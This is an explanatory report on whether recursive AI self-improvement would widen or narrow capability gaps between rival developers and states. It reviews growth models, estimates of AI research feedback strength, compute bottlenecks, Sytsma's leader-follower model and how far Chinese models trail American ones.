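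While the gap is small, its amplification is roughly the factor by which capability has grown since the start, raised to the power ε − 1. With ε = 2, the gap doubles whenever capability doubles. With ε = 1.2, capability has to grow 32-fold before the gap doubles, which takes two and a half years in this example. So an exponent slightly above 1 won't soon turn a small concession into a large disadvantage, even though it eventually leads to an asymptote. The effect of a concession also depends on how far capability rises before the next bargain.

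The two starting points can also represent B with and without a concession. Suppose A's old model raises B's capability from 1.00 to 1.05. This puts B permanently 17 days ahead of where it would have been. If ε is 2 and the two states bargain again after six months, B has 11% more capability than it would have had without the concession. If they bargain again after 0.95 years, it has 21 times as much.

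Without the concession, B would have reached the same level 17 days later. The huge ratio is a comparison on a single date, and it matters only if something can happen around that date that A cannot reverse afterwards. If B could use a short-lived lead to disable A's data centres, 17 days might be enough, but if B could only ask for better terms in a trade agreement, A might do well to postpone the talks.

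The lag stays constant only if no outside change affects the pace of improvement. If new chips doubled k for both developers, B would reach A's present level in half the time. With ε = 1, A would still be 5% ahead, but B would be nine days behind instead of 18. If A sold the new chips to B, and B ended up with more of them than A, B's k would exceed A's and the lag would start to shrink by itself, because a lasting supply of chips changes B's rate of improvement, while handing over a model advances B only once.

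The size of a gap also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo ratings, the points system for ranking players. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Programs released a year apart differ by a steady number of Elo points, which corresponds to a steady ratio of odds. AI progress may likewise be faster than exponential on one reasonable scale and not on another, so how much self-improvement amplifies a gap also depends on the scale. The time lag is the same on any scale, so telling a negotiator that a rival is three months behind is more definite than saying it is half as capable.

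### Growth without an asymptote

With ε = 2, the growth equation implies that A's capability becomes infinite after 348 days and B's after 365. Between those dates the ratio of A to B is infinite, so taken literally, the equation implies that even the smallest concession could be decisive. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He treats an asymptote as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must become dominant before that date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise notes that growth rates typically fall long before a singularity, making the curve S-shaped.

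Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to an asymptote. If the speed of progress is proportional to Q log Q instead of a power of Q, the growth rate rises forever, but Q is finite at every date. Ord thinks this could happen if Q were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, by learning from the others' work. He admits that the possibility is narrow, since a modest amount of crowding, or ideas getting harder to find, would rule it out.

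Removing the asymptote in this way protects A less than one might expect. If the speed of progress is exactly Q log Q per year, the logarithm of each developer's capability multiplies by 2.7 every year, and so does the gap between the two logarithms. A 5% lead grows to 14% after one year and 43% after two, and after three years the leader is 2.7 times as capable as the other developer. The ratio of their capabilities stays finite but grows without limit.

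Ord's other objection is more important, because it applies to every growth equation that treats self-improvement as continuous. An AI that has an idea for a better AI improves only after a person or an AI has tested the idea, trained a new model and put it to work. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, which builds up in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. He calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time.

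If generation time has a minimum, capability can't become infinite by a finite date (an asymptote). Only a limited number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability. An asymptote requires generations to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period.

Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and thereby double their own speed. If the first round takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many rounds fit within four years. But if the rounds shorten more slowly, so that the tenth takes a tenth of a year and the hundredth takes a hundredth, their total length grows without limit, and there is no date at which the researchers' speed becomes infinite.

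The size of each improvement matters much less than how quickly the generations get shorter. Ord proves that if the generation times add up to a finite total, adding a fixed amount of capability each generation is enough to produce an asymptote, where capability grows without limit in a finite time. If the total is infinite, even multiplying capability by an ever larger factor each generation will not produce one.

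Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, and improving how developers train models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from such quick loops to run out if the underlying model stays the same.

Suppose ε is again 2 and A starts at 1.05 and B at 1.00, but each developer improves only once a month, by Q²/12. After twelve months, by which time both would have reached infinity under the continuous equation, A is at 8.9 and B at 6.9, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio is 2.6 after fifteen months and 33 after seventeen. The fixed generation time removes the asymptote and delays the explosion of the gap by about half a year, but does not prevent it. Even after seventeen months, B is less than one month behind, because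 its next improvement takes it well past A's current level.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a general limit on how fast a small gap can grow if AI's contribution to research arrives after a fixed delay. During each delay, the gap, measured in logarithms, can multiply by at most the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. This ratio plays the same role as r. With Burtsev's illustrative delay of six months, a ratio of 1.2 lets the gap grow by at most 20% every six months, and at that rate it takes almost two years to double. If the ratio is 2, the gap can double every six months. More chips or researchers bring the gap's growth closer to the limit, but cannot push it higher unless they also shorten the delay.

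That is fast enough to worry A if the feedback is strong. With weak feedback, a delay of this length gives A some time to notice that a concession is becoming more damaging, though this may not be easy. Burtsev points out that when the ratio has only just risen above 1, self-amplifying progress can look much like ordinary acceleration.

Ord finds it quite plausible that each turn of the loop would raise capability by a constant percentage. In that case, growth accelerates only while the turns keep getting shorter. He describes a sequence that starts with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the turns get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the turns are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until it eventually levels off.

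This sequence limits amplification. With a constant time lag, the gap widens while the growth rate is climbing and stops widening once both developers are growing at the higher rate. If AI research becomes ten times as fast as it was at the time of the concession, the amplification is 10. A 5% lead becomes a 63% lead (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63) and stays there until growth slows. A's loss of relative capability from the concession has grown considerably, but by a finite factor that A could in principle estimate beforehand.

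Even a limited acceleration can open a wide gap if the lag is long. In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, AI raises growth in the leading economies towards 18% a year, far short of a singularity, and poor countries get the same boost ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

Ord's warning that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind therefore does not depend on an asymptote. Suppose capability doubles every year and the rival is three months behind, which puts the leader 19% ahead. If self-improvement then makes research ten times as fast, but only once a developer reaches a certain level, the rival will still speed up three months after the leader. Those three months now equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, so the leader ends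 up between five and six times as capable as the rival. If the rival started only 17 days behind, the leader would end up 38% ahead. Ord expects the wider gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

He also cautions that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an asymptote, because slow growth in one range can give way to much faster growth in another. This is a serious problem for forecasting the whole course of AI progress. A state that expects to bargain again in two years has the easier task of estimating how much faster AI will be improving by then.

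## How strong the feedback loop in AI research is

Better AI already speeds up AI research, but as of late 2026 the effect is probably too weak for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or more people, which means ε is probably still below 1. The data behind this estimate are thin, and ε has probably been rising. Most estimates of ε for a future in which AI does all of the research are somewhat above 1, but their ranges extend well below 1.

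### An estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI development as a network of quantities that affect one another. Suppose a developer makes its algorithms 1% more efficient, so that it can train an equally capable model with 1% less computing power. The developer has used up one of the easier ideas, so the next one will be harder to find. But it can also train a more capable AI, which speeds up further improvement by doing more of the research.

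The direct route contributes 1 − β to ε, where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the contribution of the route through capability by multiplying the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when the quantity before it rises by 1%. If 1% better algorithms make the AI 2% more capable, and each 1% increase in capability speeds up improvement by 0.2%, this route contributes 0.4. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a low one at any step reduces the contribution of the whole route. If β is 0.5, the direct route adds another 0.5, so ε is 0.9.

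Nobody has measured all of these elasticities, so Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition that ε exceeds 1 as a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Models gain about 6.5 points each time training compute (the computing power used in training) grows 2.7-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The third is the increase in research effort from each additional point, which has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the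 product to exceed 1.

Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point. So if switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, progress would have been accelerating by itself.

The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not then established that AI made engineers any faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. With that figure, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6 instead of 1, and ε is about 0.8 if β is 0.5.

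Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They cite a survey in which technical workers put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. On the other hand, 9% is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19% gain.

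The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements at every stage of development are included. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster too, which, for the same progress, would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic has released more capable models since Opus 4.8, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, judge that the gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

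### What the share of AI-led research shows

AI companies publish more figures on how much of their work AI does than on how much it speeds up their research. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share at over 90% for September. The company also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed the work with only high-level supervision from people. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated this figure by dividing its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by the time staff spend on them, and having its own models rate how far AI had automated each one.

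These figures leave little doubt that automation is moving fast, but ε depends on how much faster AI improves as a result. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would be 35% faster. If Claude's share later rose from 73% to 99%, also by 26 percentage points, the work left to people would shrink from 27% to 1%, and research would become 27 times as fast as it was at 73%. So a steadily rising share could have modest effects for some time and very large ones as it approaches 100%.

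The share of code written by AI is an even poorer guide. Writing code is only part of research, and people tend to produce more code when it takes less effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That is twice the productivity gain that staff reported in the spring, and even the reported gain was probably too high.

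Another problem is that Anthropic's models improved between February and August partly because of more chips and money, whereas ε measures the effect of better AI when these stay the same. Estimating ε requires knowing how much faster the same staff, with the same chips, make progress when they switch to a better model. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for randomised trials of this kind, and for data on how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

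### Returns to research when AI does all of it

If AI takes over all of the research, the returns to software research, r, determine whether progress accelerates. Researchers can try to estimate r before that happens by measuring how many times software efficiency has doubled for each doubling of the cumulative work of human researchers.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and efficiency by the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy. The computing power needed halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Chan et al. and Tadepalli give later results by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which include language models.

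| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition, later estimate | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but they rely on a crude measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill, for example, count the people who have published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that defining the field too narrowly misses relevant work in neighbouring fields, and defining it too broadly includes irrelevant work. Either mistake distorts r if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who did relevant work.

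The estimates also mostly cover only the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard. They omit later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better software around the model, and abilities that no earlier system had. Forethought thinks each omission could double r, and arrives at a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all of this progress while their supply of computing power was growing rapidly. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have run fewer experiments and missed the easy improvements that appear each time models reach a new size.

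Progress may accelerate slowly or quickly even if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4 and ε about 1.39. If nothing else slowed progress, its pace would increase tenfold in 17 months. But λ should be at most 1, because researchers hinder each other. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, ε falls to 1.28 and the tenfold increase takes 23 months.

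### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a later and more detailed estimate of ε, which is much closer to 1. It simulates a company with a fixed stock of chips, starting when AI can do all of the company's research. The median value of r is 1.2, about the same as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, but λ and β are much lower, partly because chips for experiments limit what extra labour can achieve. The medians imply an ε of 1.05. If two developers stayed a constant time apart, a small gap in capability between them would widen by about 40% with an ε of 1.05 by the time capability had grown a thousandfold, and almost fifteenfold with an ε of 1.39.

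Forethought starts from Epoch's estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, and adjusts it five times. It first doubles r because more efficient training also produces more capable models, which should be worth more than extra copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 for this adjustment, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. An allowance for improvements after training brings r to 4. Forethought then lowers r to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger models, and to 1.2 because the easiest improvements will be gone by the time AI can do all the research. The adjustments first nearly triple r and then divide it by more than three, so the result depends at least as much on judgement as on the original data.

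In Forethought's simulations, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years will. A year of progress here means what the industry has recently achieved in a year through better software and more chips combined. Forethought assumes that software contributed half of this, so making three years of progress in one year through software alone would require six years of software progress at the recent pace.

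These probabilities are limited evidence about ε because they seem to depend mainly on the speed-up assumed at the start. When AI takes over the research, the simulated company immediately speeds up by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Forethought chose this range after looking at several sources, including a survey of five researchers whose answers ran from 2 to 20. A company that becomes six times faster and stays at that pace makes six years of software progress in one year without accelerating further. About 60% of the initial speed-ups in Forethought's distribution exceed six, and about 17% exceed twenty, the speed-up needed to make ten years of progress in one. Both percentages are close to the headline results. The initial speed-up would still widen the capability gap between two developers separated by a constant time lag.

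Forethought writes that "guesswork and subjective judgement" significantly influence its results, and it puts little faith in the specific numbers. It singles out its assumption about how far software can improve before reaching its limits, which it estimates at between 6 and 16 factors of ten. Part of that range comes from guesses about how much better a learning system could be than a human brain. The initial speed-up seems just as uncertain, since no company has yet had AI that could do all of its research.

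### Experiments and chips

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If AI multiplied research labour by a thousand and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher, human or AI, would have a thousandth as many chips. They could design their experiments more carefully and abandon bad ones sooner, but at some point they would be waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace chips. If it is above 1, labour can replace chips well enough that ε is still 1 + λ − β in the long run. If it is below 1, chips eventually limit research however much labour there is, and ε falls to 1 − β, as if better AI supplied no additional labour. Progress would then keep accelerating only if it would also do so with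 a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Forethought's simulations assume an elasticity of exactly 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek did between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If a company buys much more of whichever gets cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that a shortage of chips would not stop the feedback loop.

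But the companies' models also grew, and realistic tests of new ideas may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeat the estimate, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments on models near the size of the best current ones. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour produces no extra progress without extra experiments.

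The data, 27 observations with one for each company in each year, cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on most companies' research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

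The strength of the feedback loop depends a good deal on how much developers can learn from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If that works for most new ideas, a developer with abundant AI labour can test them with little computing power. Better algorithms alone may not relieve a shortage of chips. They reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given quality, but a company that also uses them to build a stronger model still needs as many chips as before for a full-size test.

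Chips may also limit how useful new algorithms are. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and others, who retrained older systems with and without particular innovations. They account for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help larger models more, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of size. If r counted only the size-independent part, it would be about 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic, since a company with a fixed stock of chips could still benefit from large models at the size it had already reached. But the estimate suggests that r could fall a long way if the supply of chips stopped growing.

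### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in AI research, and a new method cuts the cost of running it to a tenth. The developer can now run ten times as many copies for the same money, but people still have to do the other half of the tasks, and soon the copies have nothing useful to do until people finish. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process increasingly determines how fast the whole can go.

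In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that AI can do limits how productive research can become, even with unlimited copies of the AI. The limit also depends on how far progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others. Under the model's central assumption about this, AI that can do 26% of the tasks can make research at most 2.2 times as productive. The limit is about 6 times at 50% and about 370 times at 90%. If progress on some tasks cannot make up for others at all, the limits are only 1.4, 2 and 10 times. Greater efficiency brings research closer to the limit, but only AI that can do new tasks raises it.

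Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The return on efficiency corresponds to r. Each year, the computing power needed for a given result has fallen about 2.5-fold while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an estimated return of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

The return on capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task, timed by how long a skilled person needs, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the lengths of METR's own tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this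 trend that comes from more computing power, he gets a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is taking over work more slowly than METR's pace implies. At that pace, the share of work that only people can do should shrink by about 70% in six months, but the share that Claude did not lead shrank by about a quarter between February and August 2026. These shares are not quite comparable, because people may take a while to hand over work that AI can already do. Task length may also be a poor measure of difficulty, since choosing a promising research direction can take an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

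Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this figure is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. How fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress would keep accelerating, more than all the other inputs combined. Progress kept accelerating in none of the draws where efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth, compared with 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

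Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that experiments need, so a chip shortage could stop the loop even if both returns were high. It also assumes people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot show what would happen if AI did them all. In that case the ceiling would disappear, and the developer's supply of chips would set the limit.

### The time it takes to train a model

Training the largest models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each improvement requires a new training run, extra researchers cannot make the cycle shorter than that run. A developer can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model, or by using some efficiency gains to shorten the runs. In Forethought's example, a method that makes training 30 times as efficient could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold efficiency gain for improving the model.

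Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to increase capability. When Forethought added this tradeoff to its simulations, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the initial speed-up already includes an allowance for training time and seems to determine most of the result. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Training time should matter most if ε is well above 1, because progress would soon be fast enough for a three-month wait to be a serious obstacle.

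### Research skill and broader ability

ε could exceed 1 for AI's ability to do AI research while its other abilities improved much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research for the loop to accelerate.

The two could diverge because progress is easier where a computer can check the result. An AI that tries to make a training program faster can run it and time it thousands of times a day. Cunningham and colleagues expect the same advantage in mathematics and much of programming. Chan and colleagues note that in biology, an AI may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world. This matters for bargaining between states because most of what makes a state powerful lies outside AI research.

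There is some evidence of such a gap. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Some of this surely reflects slow adoption rather than a lack of ability. Benchmark results show no sign that additional computing power improves capability less than it used to. But benchmark tasks tend to have answers that are easy to check, so they may miss the abilities that lag behind.

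Even within AI research, AI may speed up some parts much more than others, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may look explosive while the cost of that process falls. But when that cost nears zero, the total has only halved, and further progress depends on the process AI cannot improve. ε could be above 1 on every available measure during the spurt and then drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow system could discover a method that helps with everything, such as a way for models to keep learning while people use them. This would turn a narrow acceleration into a broad one with little warning.

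## Whether the follower catches up and which transfers last

If A and B were isolated, B would always be the same number of days behind A. But B's engineers read A's papers, use its products and train their own models on the output of A's models. Self-improvement may widen the gap while imitation narrows it, and whether B catches up depends on which is faster.

The growth equation implies that, while the gap between leader and follower is small, self-improvement widens it, measured in logarithms, at a yearly rate of ε − 1 times the growth rate of capability. Software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, a growth rate of about 140% a year. With an ε of 1.05, the value that Forethought's estimates imply, the gap would grow by about 7% a year. With 1.39, the higher figure from Chan and colleagues, it would grow by about 55%.

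In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) uses 15% a year as a central estimate of how fast a technology gap closes when nothing reinforces it. The figure comes from studies of how quickly past research loses its value. At that rate of imitation, the gap would shrink if ε were 1.05 and grow if it were 1.39. Even at 1.05, the gap would grow once software progress became a little more than twice as fast as it has been. But better AI should also make copying easier, so imitation may speed up.

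### Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware

A lead can also grow without any self-improvement. Sytsma's model, which the research organisation RAND published, describes a leading and a following bloc once AI can do any work that people can do. Its variables are the gaps between the two blocs: x in the quality of their technology, z in how much AI their economies use, h in the hardware for running it, and y in income per person. Each gap is a logarithm, so it is 0 at parity and about 0.7 when the leader has twice as much as the follower. The Greek letters have different meanings here from those in Jones's equation. After the leader's initial head start has ended, the gaps change as follows:

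dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

In the first equation, λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. It is negative if imitation is stronger than self-improvement, and positive if self-improvement is stronger. A λx of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years if nothing else affected the gap. β measures how much the leader's technology improves from using more AI than the follower. A bloc learns only from AI that it runs, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps.

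In the second equation, ρ measures how strongly better technology leads to wider use. The negative number λz measures how fast the follower catches up in using AI, and the τ term slows deployment when there is too little hardware. In the third equation, μ measures how strongly higher income increases investment in hardware, and λh, also negative, measures how fast the follower catches up in hardware.

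The technology gap can grow even if λx is negative. Suppose hardware is plentiful, x and z are both 1, and catch-up removes 0.2 a year from each. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap adds only 0.1 a year to the other, so both shrink. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap gains more than it loses, and both grow by about 10% a year. In general, when λx is negative and hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow if

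βρ > λx·λz

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, a loop in which using AI more widely improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. The right side is the strength of catch-up.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use more AI only if it builds more data centres, which it can pay for out of its higher income. If capital also adjusts quickly, the gaps grow when

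βμ > λx(λh + μ)

This hardware-reinvestment loop tends to be slower than the flywheel. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β and ρ are 0.9, μ is 0.1, and λx, λz and λh are all −0.2. The gaps then double about every four and a half years with scarce hardware, compared with about every year if hardware were plentiful. In another case, where the loops are weaker, the gaps would grow with plentiful hardware, but scarcity makes them shrink. They take about 30 years to halve, so a chip shortage may stop a leader from pulling away without helping the follower much.

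### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months. In about 20% of the runs, the two blocs converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow roughly 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

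λx was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and these runs took about ten years on average. Of the other 82 runs, 80 got there through hardware reinvestment and only two through the flywheel alone, because the spread of AI usually leads to a shortage of hardware. Sytsma stresses that dominance in income does not by itself give a state the power to coerce others.

The shares of runs can't be read as probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50. The gaps always grow if λx is positive, so this range guaranteed growing gaps in about 62.5% of the runs. If the range had ended at 0.10, about 42% of the runs would have converged. Sytsma derives the upper end from three assumptions: that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for technology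 in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader despite imitation.

About 78% of runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap within 20 years, compared with 5 or 6% of those with a negative λx. The model therefore gives good reason to worry about whether self-improvement is faster than imitation, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

Sytsma also tests what a follower can achieve if it acts only after the leader's income has reached five times its own. A might be in this position if a concession let B overtake it. The more effective of two policies restricts the leader's chips, its investment in hardware and what it learns from using AI. When λx is positive, even a strong version of this policy prevents a hundredfold gap in only 11.5% of the runs that would otherwise reach one, and delays it by 1.3 years on average in the rest. The other policy, which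 restricts the spread of the leader's AI to other countries, prevents the gap in less than 1% of the runs that would otherwise reach it.

The strong version works much better when λx is negative, preventing a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs. It also works better if the follower acts while the income gap is still small, succeeding about a quarter of the time when λx is positive. Late action does poorly partly because Sytsma assumes such a policy can do little to weaken the technology loop. The strong version lowers λx by 0.06, which leaves most of the loop intact if λx is 0.3.

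Sytsma does not discuss concessions, but the equations imply that the effect of a small concession usually grows or shrinks at the same rate as the gap. Suppose only technology matters, and a concession reduces A's lead by 0.05, or about 5%. If λx is 0.3, after ten years A's lead is smaller by 1, so B is 2.7 times as advanced relative to A as it would have been without the concession. If λx is −0.15, the reduction shrinks to about 0.01.

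The first of these results assumes that λx stays the same however far ahead A gets. Sytsma notes that imitation may speed up as the gap widens, because the follower has more to gain from it. Suppose λx fell steadily from 0.3 at parity to 0 when the gap reached 3. A would pull away at first, but its lead would level off at about twentyfold instead of growing without limit. An early concession would delay A's progress towards that lead but not change its final size, so the concession's effect would eventually disappear.

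### Building on the leader's newest model

Imitation could let B do more than copy A's past work. Suppose A builds a model that designs a better one, which in turn designs a third. If B can use the third model, it can use it to design a fourth without paying to develop the first two. Self-improvement would then do little to protect A's lead, because A would be selling B access to its best model for AI research.

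Jones's equation gives some idea of how much this could matter. Suppose A and B have equally many chips, and both use A's newest model to do all their research. They have equal research labour, but B's capability grows by a larger percentage because B still has easier ideas to find. If β is 0.5, the difference between the square roots of their capabilities stays constant. If A starts at 4 and B at 1, B is at 81 when A reaches 100, and at 9,801 when A reaches 10,000. The ratio of their capabilities approaches 1 even if ε is well above 1. To overtake A, B would need some other advantage, such as the money it has saved on research.

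A can respond by keeping its best models to itself and selling only weaker models, models with narrow skills, or products its AI has made. It could also limit how much outsiders use a model, which would hinder a rival that needs thousands of copies to do research. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict customers from using their models' output to train competing ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). However, a contract is hard to enforce against a company in another country. None of these measures would help if B stole the weights.

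Developers sometimes keep a model to themselves for a while. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), but the company did not release a Mythos model to the public until June, according to *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026). Its researchers therefore had a head start of more than three months over everyone who had to wait for the public release.

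If B can make full use of whatever A releases, B should not lag by much more than the time A holds its models back plus the time B needs to learn from them. B would then stay fairly close at the current pace of progress, but the same delay would protect A's lead much better if AI research sped up. A has to weigh this protection against the sales it loses by waiting.

### How far Chinese models trail

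Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. An isolated developer with fewer chips would struggle to stay that close. If B's rate of progress were 10% below A's, B would fall almost six weeks further behind every year. The Chinese lag has not grown steadily in this way, which suggests that Chinese developers are making up for their shortage of chips through imitation, greater efficiency or both.

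The size of the lag depends a good deal on which tests are used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, included non-public tests and put the model about eight months behind. NIST committed to its tests in advance, so its figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

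A single figure for the gap between two AI developers can hide large differences between skills, as it would for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. scaling01 reports that the model matched the best American one at writing fast code for AI chips, a skill that directly helps AI research by making experiments cheaper. But in a joint British and American test of cyberattack ability, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). B might therefore be close behind in the skills that drive the self-improvement loop and much further behind in those that matter in a conflict.

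The size of a lag can also depend on whether it is measured backward or forward. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched what American models could do four to five months earlier. The same analysis projects that Chinese models will need between 8.6 and 11 months from the launch of Mythos Preview to match it. The two figures would be equal if both countries were moving along the same path with a constant lag. The difference could mean that American developers are pulling away, but it may only show that Mythos Preview was an unusually large step. The projection also relies on a trend that could change.

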